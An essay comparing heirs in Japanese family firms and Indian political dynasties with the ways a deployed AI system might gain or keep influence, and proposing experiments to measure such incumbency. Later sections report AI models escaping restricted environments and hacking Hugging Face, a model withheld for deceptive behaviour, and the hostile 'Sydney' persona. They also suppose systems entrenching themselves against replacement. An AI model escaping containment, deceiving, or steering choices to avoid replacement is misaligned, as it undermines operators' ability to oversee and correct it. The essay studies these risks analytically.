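Japanese business families can look outside the family for a successor without giving up the firm. They can adopt an adult, arrange for a promising man to marry a daughter, or do both. The new son takes the family name and can become head of both the family and the business. In 2000, 98% of the 80,790 adoptions registered in Japan were of adults.

Osamu Matsuda was a 28-year-old bank employee when the head of Suzuki Motors adopted him in 1958. He married a Suzuki daughter the same year, became president in 1978, and was the fourth adopted heir to run the company. He later chose his son-in-law over his son as his successor, saying the son-in-law was more capable.

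Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues (*Adoptive expectations*, 2013) followed 1,367 Japanese companies from 1962 to 2000. They call adopted sons and sons-in-law "non-blood heirs". The table shows average returns, with property and shareholdings adjusted to estimated market values.

| Who ran the company | Average return on assets (%) |
|---|---|
| Founder | 7.12 |
| Non-blood heir | 5.81 |
| Blood heir | 4.57 |
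| Professional manager, with the family still a large shareholder | 3.75 |
| No founding family in control | 4.24 |

These averages mix companies of different ages, sizes and industries. After adjusting for these differences, companies run by non-blood heirs still earned 0.56 points more than those run by blood heirs. Companies run by blood heirs earned 0.34 points more than companies without a founding family in control, the opposite of what the Danish and American results would suggest.

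Mehrotra and colleagues also looked at 425 successions. Returns rose 2.2 points more after a non-blood heir took over than after a blood heir did, and 3.0 points more than after a professional manager did. Only 42 of these successions involved non-blood heirs, so a few unusual companies could have influenced the averages.

A blood heir receives the post and also grows up with the family's genes, wealth and upbringing. An adopted heir receives the post, the surname and authority over the family's shares, but he grew up elsewhere and the family chose him as an adult. If inheriting a secure post were enough to make managers careless, adopted heirs should have done badly too. Their success suggests that heirs' poor performance in other countries comes from who gets the post. Non-blood heirs were also twice as likely as blood heirs to have a degree from a university that admits students purely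 on merit.

A wider pool could also explain why blood heirs did fairly well. A father who can adopt a replacement doesn't have to appoint his least able son, and a son who knows this has a reason to work. Ambitious managers may join family firms and work harder if they could become the heir. Mehrotra and colleagues could not measure how much each of these effects contributed.

### Doubts about the Japanese result

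Blind and Lottanti von Mandach (2015), in *Not a Coincidence*, doubt that adoption itself did much to bring talent into family firms. They checked seven non-blood heirs whom Mehrotra and colleagues mention by name. Four were sons-in-law whom the family never adopted, and adoption did not come before marriage in any of the seven. Many adult adoptions in postwar Japan served to reduce inheritance tax. On this view, arranged marriage brought in the talent, and adoption was often a legal formality afterwards or didn't happen.

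This changes the explanation more than the main conclusion. A son-in-law still comes from outside the family, so a family with a daughter can look beyond its own sons. But the pool is smaller than adoption alone would allow, because the manager must be unmarried and he and the daughter must both agree to marry. Sons are also at less risk of being replaced, since a son with no sisters can't lose his place to a brother-in-law, and a son whose sisters have all married other people faces little risk.

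Successful firms may also attract better sons-in-law. A talented manager who gives up his name and career to join another family will prefer a healthy business to a failing one. This could explain why non-blood heirs ran more profitable companies, but it doesn't easily explain why returns rose after they took over.

Blind and Lottanti von Mandach suggest another cause for that rise. Chief executives tend to perform worse after many years in the job, which leaves a successor more room for improvement. If non-blood heirs mostly followed men who had served very long, returns would have risen more under these heirs even if they were no abler than blood heirs. Mehrotra and colleagues controlled for whether the departing head was over 65, but not for how long he had served. They also left out 117 successions that came within seven years of an earlier one, and did not report results with these included.

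Blind and Lottanti von Mandach report evidence that neither family firms nor non-blood heirs performed better in the last decade of the study. It is still plausible that families do better when they can choose an heir from more people, and the American evidence fits that idea, but the Japanese data don't establish how much better.

### Heirs to Indian seats

About 10% of the members of India's national parliament are children of former members. George (2019), in *Like Father, Like Son?*, measured how politicians' heirs in India affected the places they represented. He took state and national elections since 2003 in which a relative of a former officeholder ran against a candidate with no such family tie, and compared places where the heir barely won with places where the heir barely lost.

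After one term, villages represented by an heir had worse public services. Their households were less likely to live in a brick house or own a refrigerator, mobile phone or vehicle. Voters also rated the heirs' work lower. A one-standard-deviation increase in a village's exposure to heirs lowered its wealth rank by 12 percentile points. The other studies of heirs in close races that George reviews usually find harm too.

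The two candidates in a close race can still differ, even though the close result makes the places being compared alike. If an heir gets 5 points of the vote from people who were loyal to his father but only ties with a newcomer, the newcomer must have gained 5 points more than the heir for other reasons, perhaps ability or hard work. The heirs in close races may therefore be unusually weak, even though the heirs and their rivals in George's data had similar backgrounds.

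George used changes in parties' popularity to estimate how the average heir, who wins by about 10 points, performs in office. When the party has a terrible year, such an heir can end up in a close race through no fault of his own. In a very good year, only a weak heir would come close to losing. George found that heirs in close races did particularly badly in office when their party was popular, and less badly when it was unpopular. He estimated that the average heir is much better for local development than one who is usually in close races, but still worse than a politician from outside these families.

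### Why Indian heirs did worse

Inherited votes may reduce an heir's effort because he can win without doing much for his constituents. George tested this using changes to constituency boundaries, which alter how much of the father's old territory the heir represents. When the overlap grew by 10%, the same heir's vote share rose by 1.2 percentage points, and the share of local development projects he completed fell by 2.8 percentage points.

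An heir's talent doesn't change when officials redraw a boundary, so this comparison separates effort from ability. One possible weakness is that a father may already have finished the easiest projects in his old territory. George calculates that reduced effort explains about 40% of the difference in performance between heirs and other politicians.

George thinks weaker ability explains part of the rest. Sons-in-law did significantly better in office than sons, and sons with brothers did better than only sons. A family with several sons has more candidates to choose from, and a son-in-law comes from another family. The pattern resembles the Japanese one, and George also cites research on hired managers in family firms as a parallel.

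### Founders who work for their children

George distinguishes the effect of heirs from that of founders, the politicians who start a dynasty. A founder who hopes to pass on a seat may care more about the long run and want voters to think well of the family.

He isolated this effect by looking at villages that a founder had represented but that moved to another constituency before the heir entered politics. These villages were wealthier and had better public services than other villages in the same present-day constituency. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to founders raised a village's wealth ranking by 1.5 percentile points.

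Politicians' hopes that a son will follow them into office seem to explain part of this. Women face high barriers in Indian politics, so politicians with a son were twice as likely to start a dynasty as those with only daughters, after allowing for the number of children. Those with a son were also 2 percentage points more likely to complete local projects and 6 points more likely to hold the required quarterly meetings with officials.

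If Danish business owners also put in extra effort when they have a son, a first-born son would affect the firm before he takes over, which would weaken the Danish instrument. George avoids this problem when he estimates the overall effect of a dynasty. He compares places whose past members had a son with places whose past members did not, and counts the father's extra effort as part of the effect.

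Places whose politicians had a son developed faster at first. They fell behind after the next generation took over, and by the end of the period they were poorer. Overall, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to dynastic rule lowered a village's wealth ranking by 7 percentile points. Neither the early gain nor the later loss appeared in strongholds of parties with norms against dynasties, such as the Communist parties. This makes it less likely that some other difference between politicians with and without sons produced the pattern.

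### Owners can appoint an heir, but voters have to elect one

An heir to a firm and an heir to a seat can both perform badly and keep their positions, but for different reasons. Shareholders normally have votes in proportion to their shares. A family with a majority of the votes can give the top job to a daughter with no name recognition. The other shareholders can complain or sell their shares, but they can't outvote the family.

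A son who inherits 60% of a company's voting shares keeps those votes until he sells the shares, but a politician who wins 60% of the vote can't pass that support on as reliably. In India, the correlation between parents' and children's vote shares was 0.23, about a third of the correlation between one politician's own results in different elections. A political heir must also win a nomination, and voters who were loyal to his father can change their minds.

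A bad choice of heir also hurts different people in business and in politics. An owner with 60% of the shares bears 60 cents of every dollar that shareholders lose, which gives the family a strong reason to avoid an incompetent heir. Families can often control a listed company with much less. Pérez-González reports an average family stake of 18% among Standard & Poor's 500 companies with family owners. A family with that stake bears only 18 cents of each dollar lost but keeps all the satisfaction and status of having a relative in charge. A politician's family may lose almost nothing when an heir in office leaves a village without a road.

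Ownership gave Japanese heirs very secure jobs. Blood heirs ran their companies for an average of 18.7 years, about as long as non-blood heirs (18.4 years), even though the blood heirs' companies earned less. Professional managers in family firms lasted an average of 6.3 years.

### Keeping a position without being better at the job

Heirs' poor results show that people can keep a position without doing the job better than their potential replacements would. A controlling shareholder's son can remain chief executive while profits fall, and voters loyal to an Indian heir's father can re-elect the heir while fewer projects get finished. Long tenure in a firm or a legislature is therefore weak evidence of greater ability.

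Ability still affects how well people do the job. American heirs from selective colleges avoided the losses that other heirs caused, and Indian sons-in-law did better than sons. Ability also matters for founders, since most of them had to build a company or win an election without a parent's position to help them. A family firm that loses money for long enough will fail, no matter how many shares the family owns.

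Heirs may also be good at keeping power even if they use it badly for others. George's model separates the skills that help a politician govern from assets, such as a known name or a powerful network, that help win elections without improving performance in office. An heir who neglects village roads may still be good at managing those assets, for instance by keeping his father's allies loyal. George's data on projects and household wealth would not measure that skill.

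## Which causes of advantage a deployed AI could share

The people who hold power aren't usually the cleverest. A president or committee chair is powerful mainly because of the position, and an heir can keep control of a family firm while its profits fall. An AI system might therefore gain influence by being given a role in an institution, with its own tasks and permissions, even if it is no cleverer than the people around it. If holding that role made the system harder to replace, it would have an incumbency advantage too.

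### Power from position

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, made an early version of the first part of this argument, as a reason to worry less about AI. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) She was answering the claim that AI systems would come to control the future because they were smarter than humans. She replied that large differences in power between people don't seem to come from intelligence. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and elected representatives are only slightly smarter than other people.

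What people can do depends heavily on whether they have a job, a vote, an audience or the presidency. Grace concluded that an AI system's power would also depend on the role and rights people gave it, and that they might not give it many rights.

This is less reassuring if people hand over important roles anyway. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will push companies and governments to do so, because those that insist on human labour and close human oversight will fall behind. Politicians might still pass laws but rely on AI systems to tell them which to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. People could then lose influence without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues support this prediction with incentives and historical comparisons, such as oil-rich states that depend less on their taxpayers, rather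 than measurements of AI systems in office.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument from position doesn't depend on that assumption, because a system with today's abilities could be hard to remove. It does assume that those who have more control now will tend to keep it or gain more, which Grace doubts as a general rule. The evidence on politicians gives her some support, since holding office helps members of the US House but has no clear benefit for legislators in several other countries. Whether an AI system would benefit from already being deployed depends on which causes of the incumbency advantage apply to it.

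### A familiar name

Name recognition can help a candidate who has no record, at least when voters know little else. An AI system would benefit in the same way only if people chose it partly because they knew its name.

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, is certainly well known. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and earlier in the year the company claimed that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly visits as the next largest AI app. These are OpenAI's own figures, and its rivals are also well known. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, says that Google and Meta each claim about a billion monthly users for their assistants, which is hard to compare with OpenAI's weekly count.

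ChatGPT's popularity alone doesn't show that its name matters, since people may simply think it is better. One rough check is whether the same model stays the most capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to Epoch's findings, reported in July 2026 in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead had changed hands 17 times since then, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

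ChatGPT kept growing through all these changes, so most of its users were not simply choosing the best model. Familiarity could explain why they stayed, but so could habit, a free version, or the second-best model being good enough for most everyday questions.

Familiarity also has limits. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT's growth slowed in autumn 2025, after users reacted badly to the new GPT-5 model and competition increased. The chatbot approached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected.

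Many of those users were upset about losing an older model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. The protests kept it available for about six more months, until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. The protesters knew GPT-4o from long use, so their support was closer to the personal vote that a House member earns by representing people than to the effect of a name on a lawn sign.

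A deployed AI therefore has part of this advantage. Most people know the name ChatGPT better than its model's version number, and an official may use an AI tool at work without knowing which model it runs on. So the advantage may belong to the developer rather than the model.

### Rivals that keep coming

Challenger deterrence would apply to a deployed AI system if strong competitors stayed out because it was already in place. They would most likely do so because switching systems takes work. An institution may have to rewrite software, move records and retrain staff, so a rival has to be enough better to justify that work.

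In the invented example below, an institution compares its current system with one rival when the contract ends. The two are equally good on average, but the difference in their value to the institution has a standard deviation of 10 points. The institution switches only if the rival's lead exceeds the cost of switching.

| Cost of switching (points, invented) | Chance that the current system stays | Chance that the rival wins |
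|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 31% |
| 10 | 84% | 16% |

With a switching cost of 5 points, the installed system is more than twice as likely to win as an equally good rival. Deterrence begins when the rival's developer decides that a 31% or 16% chance of winning doesn't justify the expense of preparing a bid. The institution then has nothing to compare its current system with, and may keep it even when a better one exists.

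Across the industry, there is little sign that incumbents deter challengers. Strong rivals have kept appearing, as the 17 changes of leader show. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Developers also risk less than many politicians do by challenging an incumbent. A state legislator may have to give up a seat to run for Congress, but a company that loses a contract can still offer the same model to other customers.

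Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used daily data from January to April 2025 to study how users move between large language models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT. The data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through a single connection. Use of new models rose quickly, then levelled off or grew more slowly after a few weeks. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro followed this pattern, although few people expected a Google model to be among the best. Each of the four popular apps he examined used a mix of models, so these apps could adopt a new model without dropping an old one.

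But some demand was surprisingly persistent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), compared with $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without extended reasoning, Claude scored 60.4% on a coding test, compared with Gemini's 72.9%. Claude still processed more tokens on OpenRouter than Gemini did.

Technical switching costs can't easily explain this, because OpenRouter exists to make switching easy. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the tests missed, which would again be selection, that its brand may have helped, or that coding tools may have worked better with it. His data come from people who chose OpenRouter and leave out people using ChatGPT's own app. Both groups might behave differently from a tax office with one supplier and a five-year contract.

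An AI system in the open market therefore seems to lack this advantage. One built deeply into an institution's software could have it, but Fradkin's data don't cover that case.

### Models that prefer text written by models

Unlike a politician, an AI system has no old colleagues who owe it favours. Kulveit and colleagues list this as a reason for governments to adopt AI, since systems that remain under control don't build their own power bases as officials can. But if institutions use AI systems to choose between applications or bids, those systems could favour work produced by other AI systems.

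*AI-AI Bias* (2024), by Laurito and colleagues, found that language models tended to prefer descriptions written by language models. The researchers collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers (their abstracts) and 250 films (plot summaries), and had five language models write their own versions. The same five models then chose between a human description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time.

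If a model liked its own writing best, it would have something closer to a network, because copies of it in different offices would support each other's work. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the published data to test this. He compared how often each model chose its own text over a person's with how often it chose another model's:

| Descriptions | Chose its own text (%) | Chose another model's text (%) | Difference (points, with 95% interval) |
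|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8 | 77.5 | 1.3 (−2.6 to 5.3) |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5 | 61.5 | −1.0 (−4.6 to 2.7) |
| Film summaries | 67.4 | 62.0 | 5.4 (−1.3 to 12.1) |

This comparison works because every model both wrote and judged descriptions. If GPT-4 writes attractive descriptions, or another model nearly always prefers AI text, some of the percentages rise, but the two columns are affected equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

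To see whether chance could explain the differences, Żatuchin reassigned the judges' names in all 120 possible ways. For products, 29 of the 120 arrangements produced a difference at least as large as the actual 1.3 points, so chance could easily explain it. Over all three sets the difference was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would have detected a true preference of 5 points 97% of the time, but it provides little evidence about one below 3 points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, also showed no sign of favouring each other.

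Żatuchin also reanalysed a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using either a passage found by a search or one written by a model. Models leaned towards their own passages about 15 points more than towards other models' passages. But a model's own passage usually repeats the answer the model would have given anyway, so the models may have been agreeing with the content rather than preferring their own writing.

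The systems in these experiments are several generations old, and choosing between product descriptions is very different from awarding a contract. The shared preference also helps whoever submits the text, such as a person who asks a chatbot to polish a job application, and doesn't change the chatbot's own position. So AI systems have at most a weak substitute for a network, and the available evidence suggests that the preference is for AI text in general, not for any one model's.

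### Budgets that belong to someone else

Members of Congress can raise money, hire staff and use both to win reelection. An AI system's budget, computing power and access to data come from the institution that operates it. Grace notes that AI systems generally don't receive wages and that the money from their work goes to the people who own them. An AI system therefore normally can't save money and gain influence over time, as a well-paid worker can.

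An AI system that owns nothing can still control how other people's money is spent. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to let AI systems make more decisions about hiring, investments and suppliers. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system spend $1 million a month on supplies. Sellers then have a reason to adapt their products and prices to whatever the system tends to choose. If they later realized they would lose business under a different system, they might argue for keeping the current one. The system would then have gained allies, somewhat as a committee chair attracts donations from the industries the committee regulates. This is only a possibility that no study cited here has observed.

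Revenue from a successful model can also speed up its replacement. ChatGPT's subscribers pay OpenAI, which can use the money to train the next model. By contrast, a House member's donors don't usually fund a successor while the member still wants the job.

However, an AI system can sometimes get past its assigned limits and reach resources that nobody gave it. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that OpenAI later admitted other incidents in which its systems had escaped the restricted environments meant to contain them. But breaking into a computer for a while is very different from having a secure budget that helps a system keep its post, and deployed AI systems mostly lack that kind of resource.

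### Deciding what people choose from

Agenda control is the cause an AI system can most easily share, because many people use these systems to narrow down their options. A manager who asks for the best three of 200 job applications will probably never read the other 197.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager can have formal authority while an assistant has much of the real authority, because the manager often lacks the time or knowledge to do anything except accept the assistant's advice.

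In a simplified version of their model, let E be the chance that the manager learns enough to judge the options, and let e be the chance that the assistant does. A manager who is well informed decides alone. One who isn't accepts the assistant's recommendation, as long as their interests are close enough. Then:

assistant's real authority = (1 − E) × e

| Manager's situation (invented) | E | e | Decisions the assistant effectively makes |
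|---|---|---|---|
| Has time to check most recommendations | 0.8 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Has five times as many decisions to make | 0.2 | 0.9 | 72% |

The assistant is equally capable in both rows and has no right to decide in either, but its influence grows because the manager is busier. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that give subordinates real authority, and institutions often turn to AI when they have too much to do or too little time. In their model, a better-informed assistant also gives the manager less reason to gather information. A better AI system could therefore gain influence through both a higher e and a lower E.

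Albania is almost the opposite case. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. The decree that appointed his government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. No other AI system had held such a title, but Diella can't gather votes in parliament or build a following in a party. Its effect on contracts depends on what officials let it do and how carefully they check its work, neither of which can be inferred from its title. An unnamed program that shortlists bidders in an ordinary city could have more real authority.

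Experiments suggest that AI systems can influence decisions by how they present things. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a writing assistant. When the researchers set the assistant to suggest text on one side, people wrote more in favour of that side, and their opinions in a later survey leaned the same way.

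Some systems go further and make the choice themselves. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Allouah and colleagues in which AI shopping agents could concentrate demand on a few products. When the developer updated a model, products' market shares could shift substantially. A seller might lose many customers even though no customer's tastes had changed.

Assistants are also starting to suggest other software. Engadget's reporters watched OpenAI demonstrate ChatGPT finding plugins, or add-on tools, during a conversation, and compared this to sponsored results on Google. If users mostly accept the first suggestion, the developer's rules for ranking plugins will determine which ones succeed.

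The people who present options to an AI system can have power over it too. Żatuchin found that in half of the runs that recorded the order of the descriptions, at least 40% of the choices depended on which description came first. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chose the first option 92% of the time in one run. An official who lists the bids for such a system could steer its decision by choosing their order.

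An AI system can therefore have agenda control, though how much depends on how closely people check its work. Whether this control helps it stay in place is a separate question, as it is for committee chairs. The control would help if the institution asked the system to compare possible replacements or write the requirements for the next contract. A system trained on the institution's past documents might list its own features as requirements because those documents describe them. Żatuchin's results offer some reassurance about models favouring their own prose, but the experiments did not test whether a model would recommend replacing itself.

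### A successor chosen by the developer

An AI system's counterpart to a political heir is its successor model, which can inherit its users. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for everyone using the free version of ChatGPT or its cheapest subscription, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. OpenAI said that, in its own tests, Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant. Luna became these users' model without their having to choose it, whether or not they noticed the difference.

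Choosing an AI model is more like voting for a Norwegian party list than choosing between individual candidates. A ChatGPT user can switch to Gemini or Claude but normally can't decide which model OpenAI puts first. The protests over GPT-4o show that users can sometimes make a developer change which models it offers, at least for a while.

A new default model has an even easier start than most political heirs because it takes over at once, without needing a nomination or votes. Its start is more like that of a relative whom the controlling shareholder appoints to run a family firm, although the model's customers can leave more easily than a minority shareholder can change the management.

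A politician whose party drops her can join another party or run alone, but a retired closed model can't move to another company, because its developer controls the only copies. Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it after its developer retires it.

A model's time in use may help its successor, as a long career in the US Congress seems to help a member's relatives. In Fradkin's data, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, while use of the main rivals showed no obvious change. The new model seems to have taken its users mainly from the old one. They may have stayed with Claude because they trusted the brand or had adapted their software to it, or because they wanted the best coding model both times. The study is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

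Models can also pass on traits without passing on a position. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations online, news outlets covered them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then lead even unrelated models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, into similar behaviour, though this gave Sydney no office. Developers now usually adjust their public models to prevent the behaviour.

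This affects whether an AI system could build lasting power through its successors. The developer chooses the next model, which can inherit all of the current model's users without continuing its policies. The changes in market shares after updates suggest that the new model may behave quite differently.

### Can the operator simply turn it off?

One objection is that an AI system keeps its position only as long as its operator wants it to. A company can cancel a system's permissions in an afternoon, while voters usually have to wait years to remove a politician. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists a version of this objection, in which people build an off-switch into every AI system and use it when one becomes dangerous.

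Developers sometimes decide not to release a model. Engadget cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of deceptive behaviour. That decision came before the public had begun to rely on the model, when stopping it was relatively easy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence makes withdrawal harder over time. They compare AI to lawyers, without whom people often can't deal with the legal system at all. If enough of an economy or government ran through AI, giving it up would cut people off from much of what others do. Companies may also stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, even before the AI can do it well. The skills needed to replace the AI could then be gone by the time anyone wanted to replace it.

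An invented example shows how this could protect a faulty system. A city installs an AI system to process benefit claims and later finds that its mistakes will cost $300,000 over the next year. The city compares this with the cost of going back to human staff:

| When the city finds the problem (invented) | Cost of going back to staff | Cost of keeping the system for a year | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
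| After one month, with the old team still there | $50,000 | $300,000 | Withdraw |
| After three years, with the team gone | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | Keep |

The system is no better after three years, and the city has the same legal right to remove it, but doing so has become harder. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the city keeps its formal authority over the decision but loses some of its real authority.

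The reply is convincing about AI in general but weaker for any particular system. The city in the example could avoid the $2 million by buying another company's AI. The apps Fradkin studied already used several models, which makes it easier to drop one. Dependence may therefore make it very hard to return to human work but do little to keep the current model from being replaced. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about the difficulty of returning to human work, which doesn't require any one system to have an incumbency advantage.

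A single system is harder to remove when it holds records in a format that other systems can't read, or when an institution's staff and software have adapted to it over many years. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping copies of their data, regularly testing a second system and retaining some people who know how to do the work. These measures cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so an institution under pressure to save may skip them.

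Grace points out that people have reason to avoid even a capable AI system if they can't tell what it will do. An institution that remains suspicious may check its system's work and keep an alternative ready. If the system seems to work well for a long time, the institution could become less cautious, which would give the system an advantage even if its owners never decided to grant it one.

### A close-contest test for AI systems

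Most of the evidence on AI systems shows either that a cause of incumbency advantage could apply to them or that a popular product stays popular. Neither finding measures how much being already in use raises a system's chance of being kept. The close-election method could measure that effect, and public procurement would be a natural place to try it.

Many public bodies score each bid and award the contract to the highest-scoring one. A researcher could collect contracts for AI systems and compare how often companies that won by a fraction of a point, and companies that lost by the same margin, won the next contract from the same institution. If narrow winners won the next one 60% of the time and narrow losers 40%, winning the first contract would raise a company's chance of winning the next by 20 percentage points.

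Detecting a difference of that size would take about 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers, and detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 400 of each. Both figures are minimums, because allowing for the link between this contract's score and the next result makes the estimate less precise.

The comparison would fail if officials adjusted the scores to get the winner they wanted. Researchers could check whether companies that already held the contract won a suspiciously large share of the closest contests, as they have for US House elections. They would also have to decide whether to follow the model or its developer from one round to the next. Following the developer would be more practical, as Lee followed parties in House elections, because models change so often that the winning one may be gone by the next round. That would measure the developer's advantage but not the model's.

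AI systems also allow an experiment that no legislature could run, because an operator can install copies of the same system in many offices at once, while a senator can represent only one state. Suppose a government assigned system A to 100 randomly chosen offices and system B to another 100, then let every office choose freely after a year, with no contract restricting the choice. If 70% of the first group chose A and only 35% of the second did, a year of using A instead of B would have raised A's chance of selection by 35 points. Random assignment would rule out the possibility that A had gone to the offices it suited best.

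The government could then vary one cause at a time. It could hide the systems' names from some offices to measure how much the name mattered, and pay other offices' switching costs to measure how much those costs had kept them from changing systems. In a third group, staff could write the list of requirements without help from the installed system, which would test agenda control. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published either the procurement comparison or this kind of experiment on AI systems.
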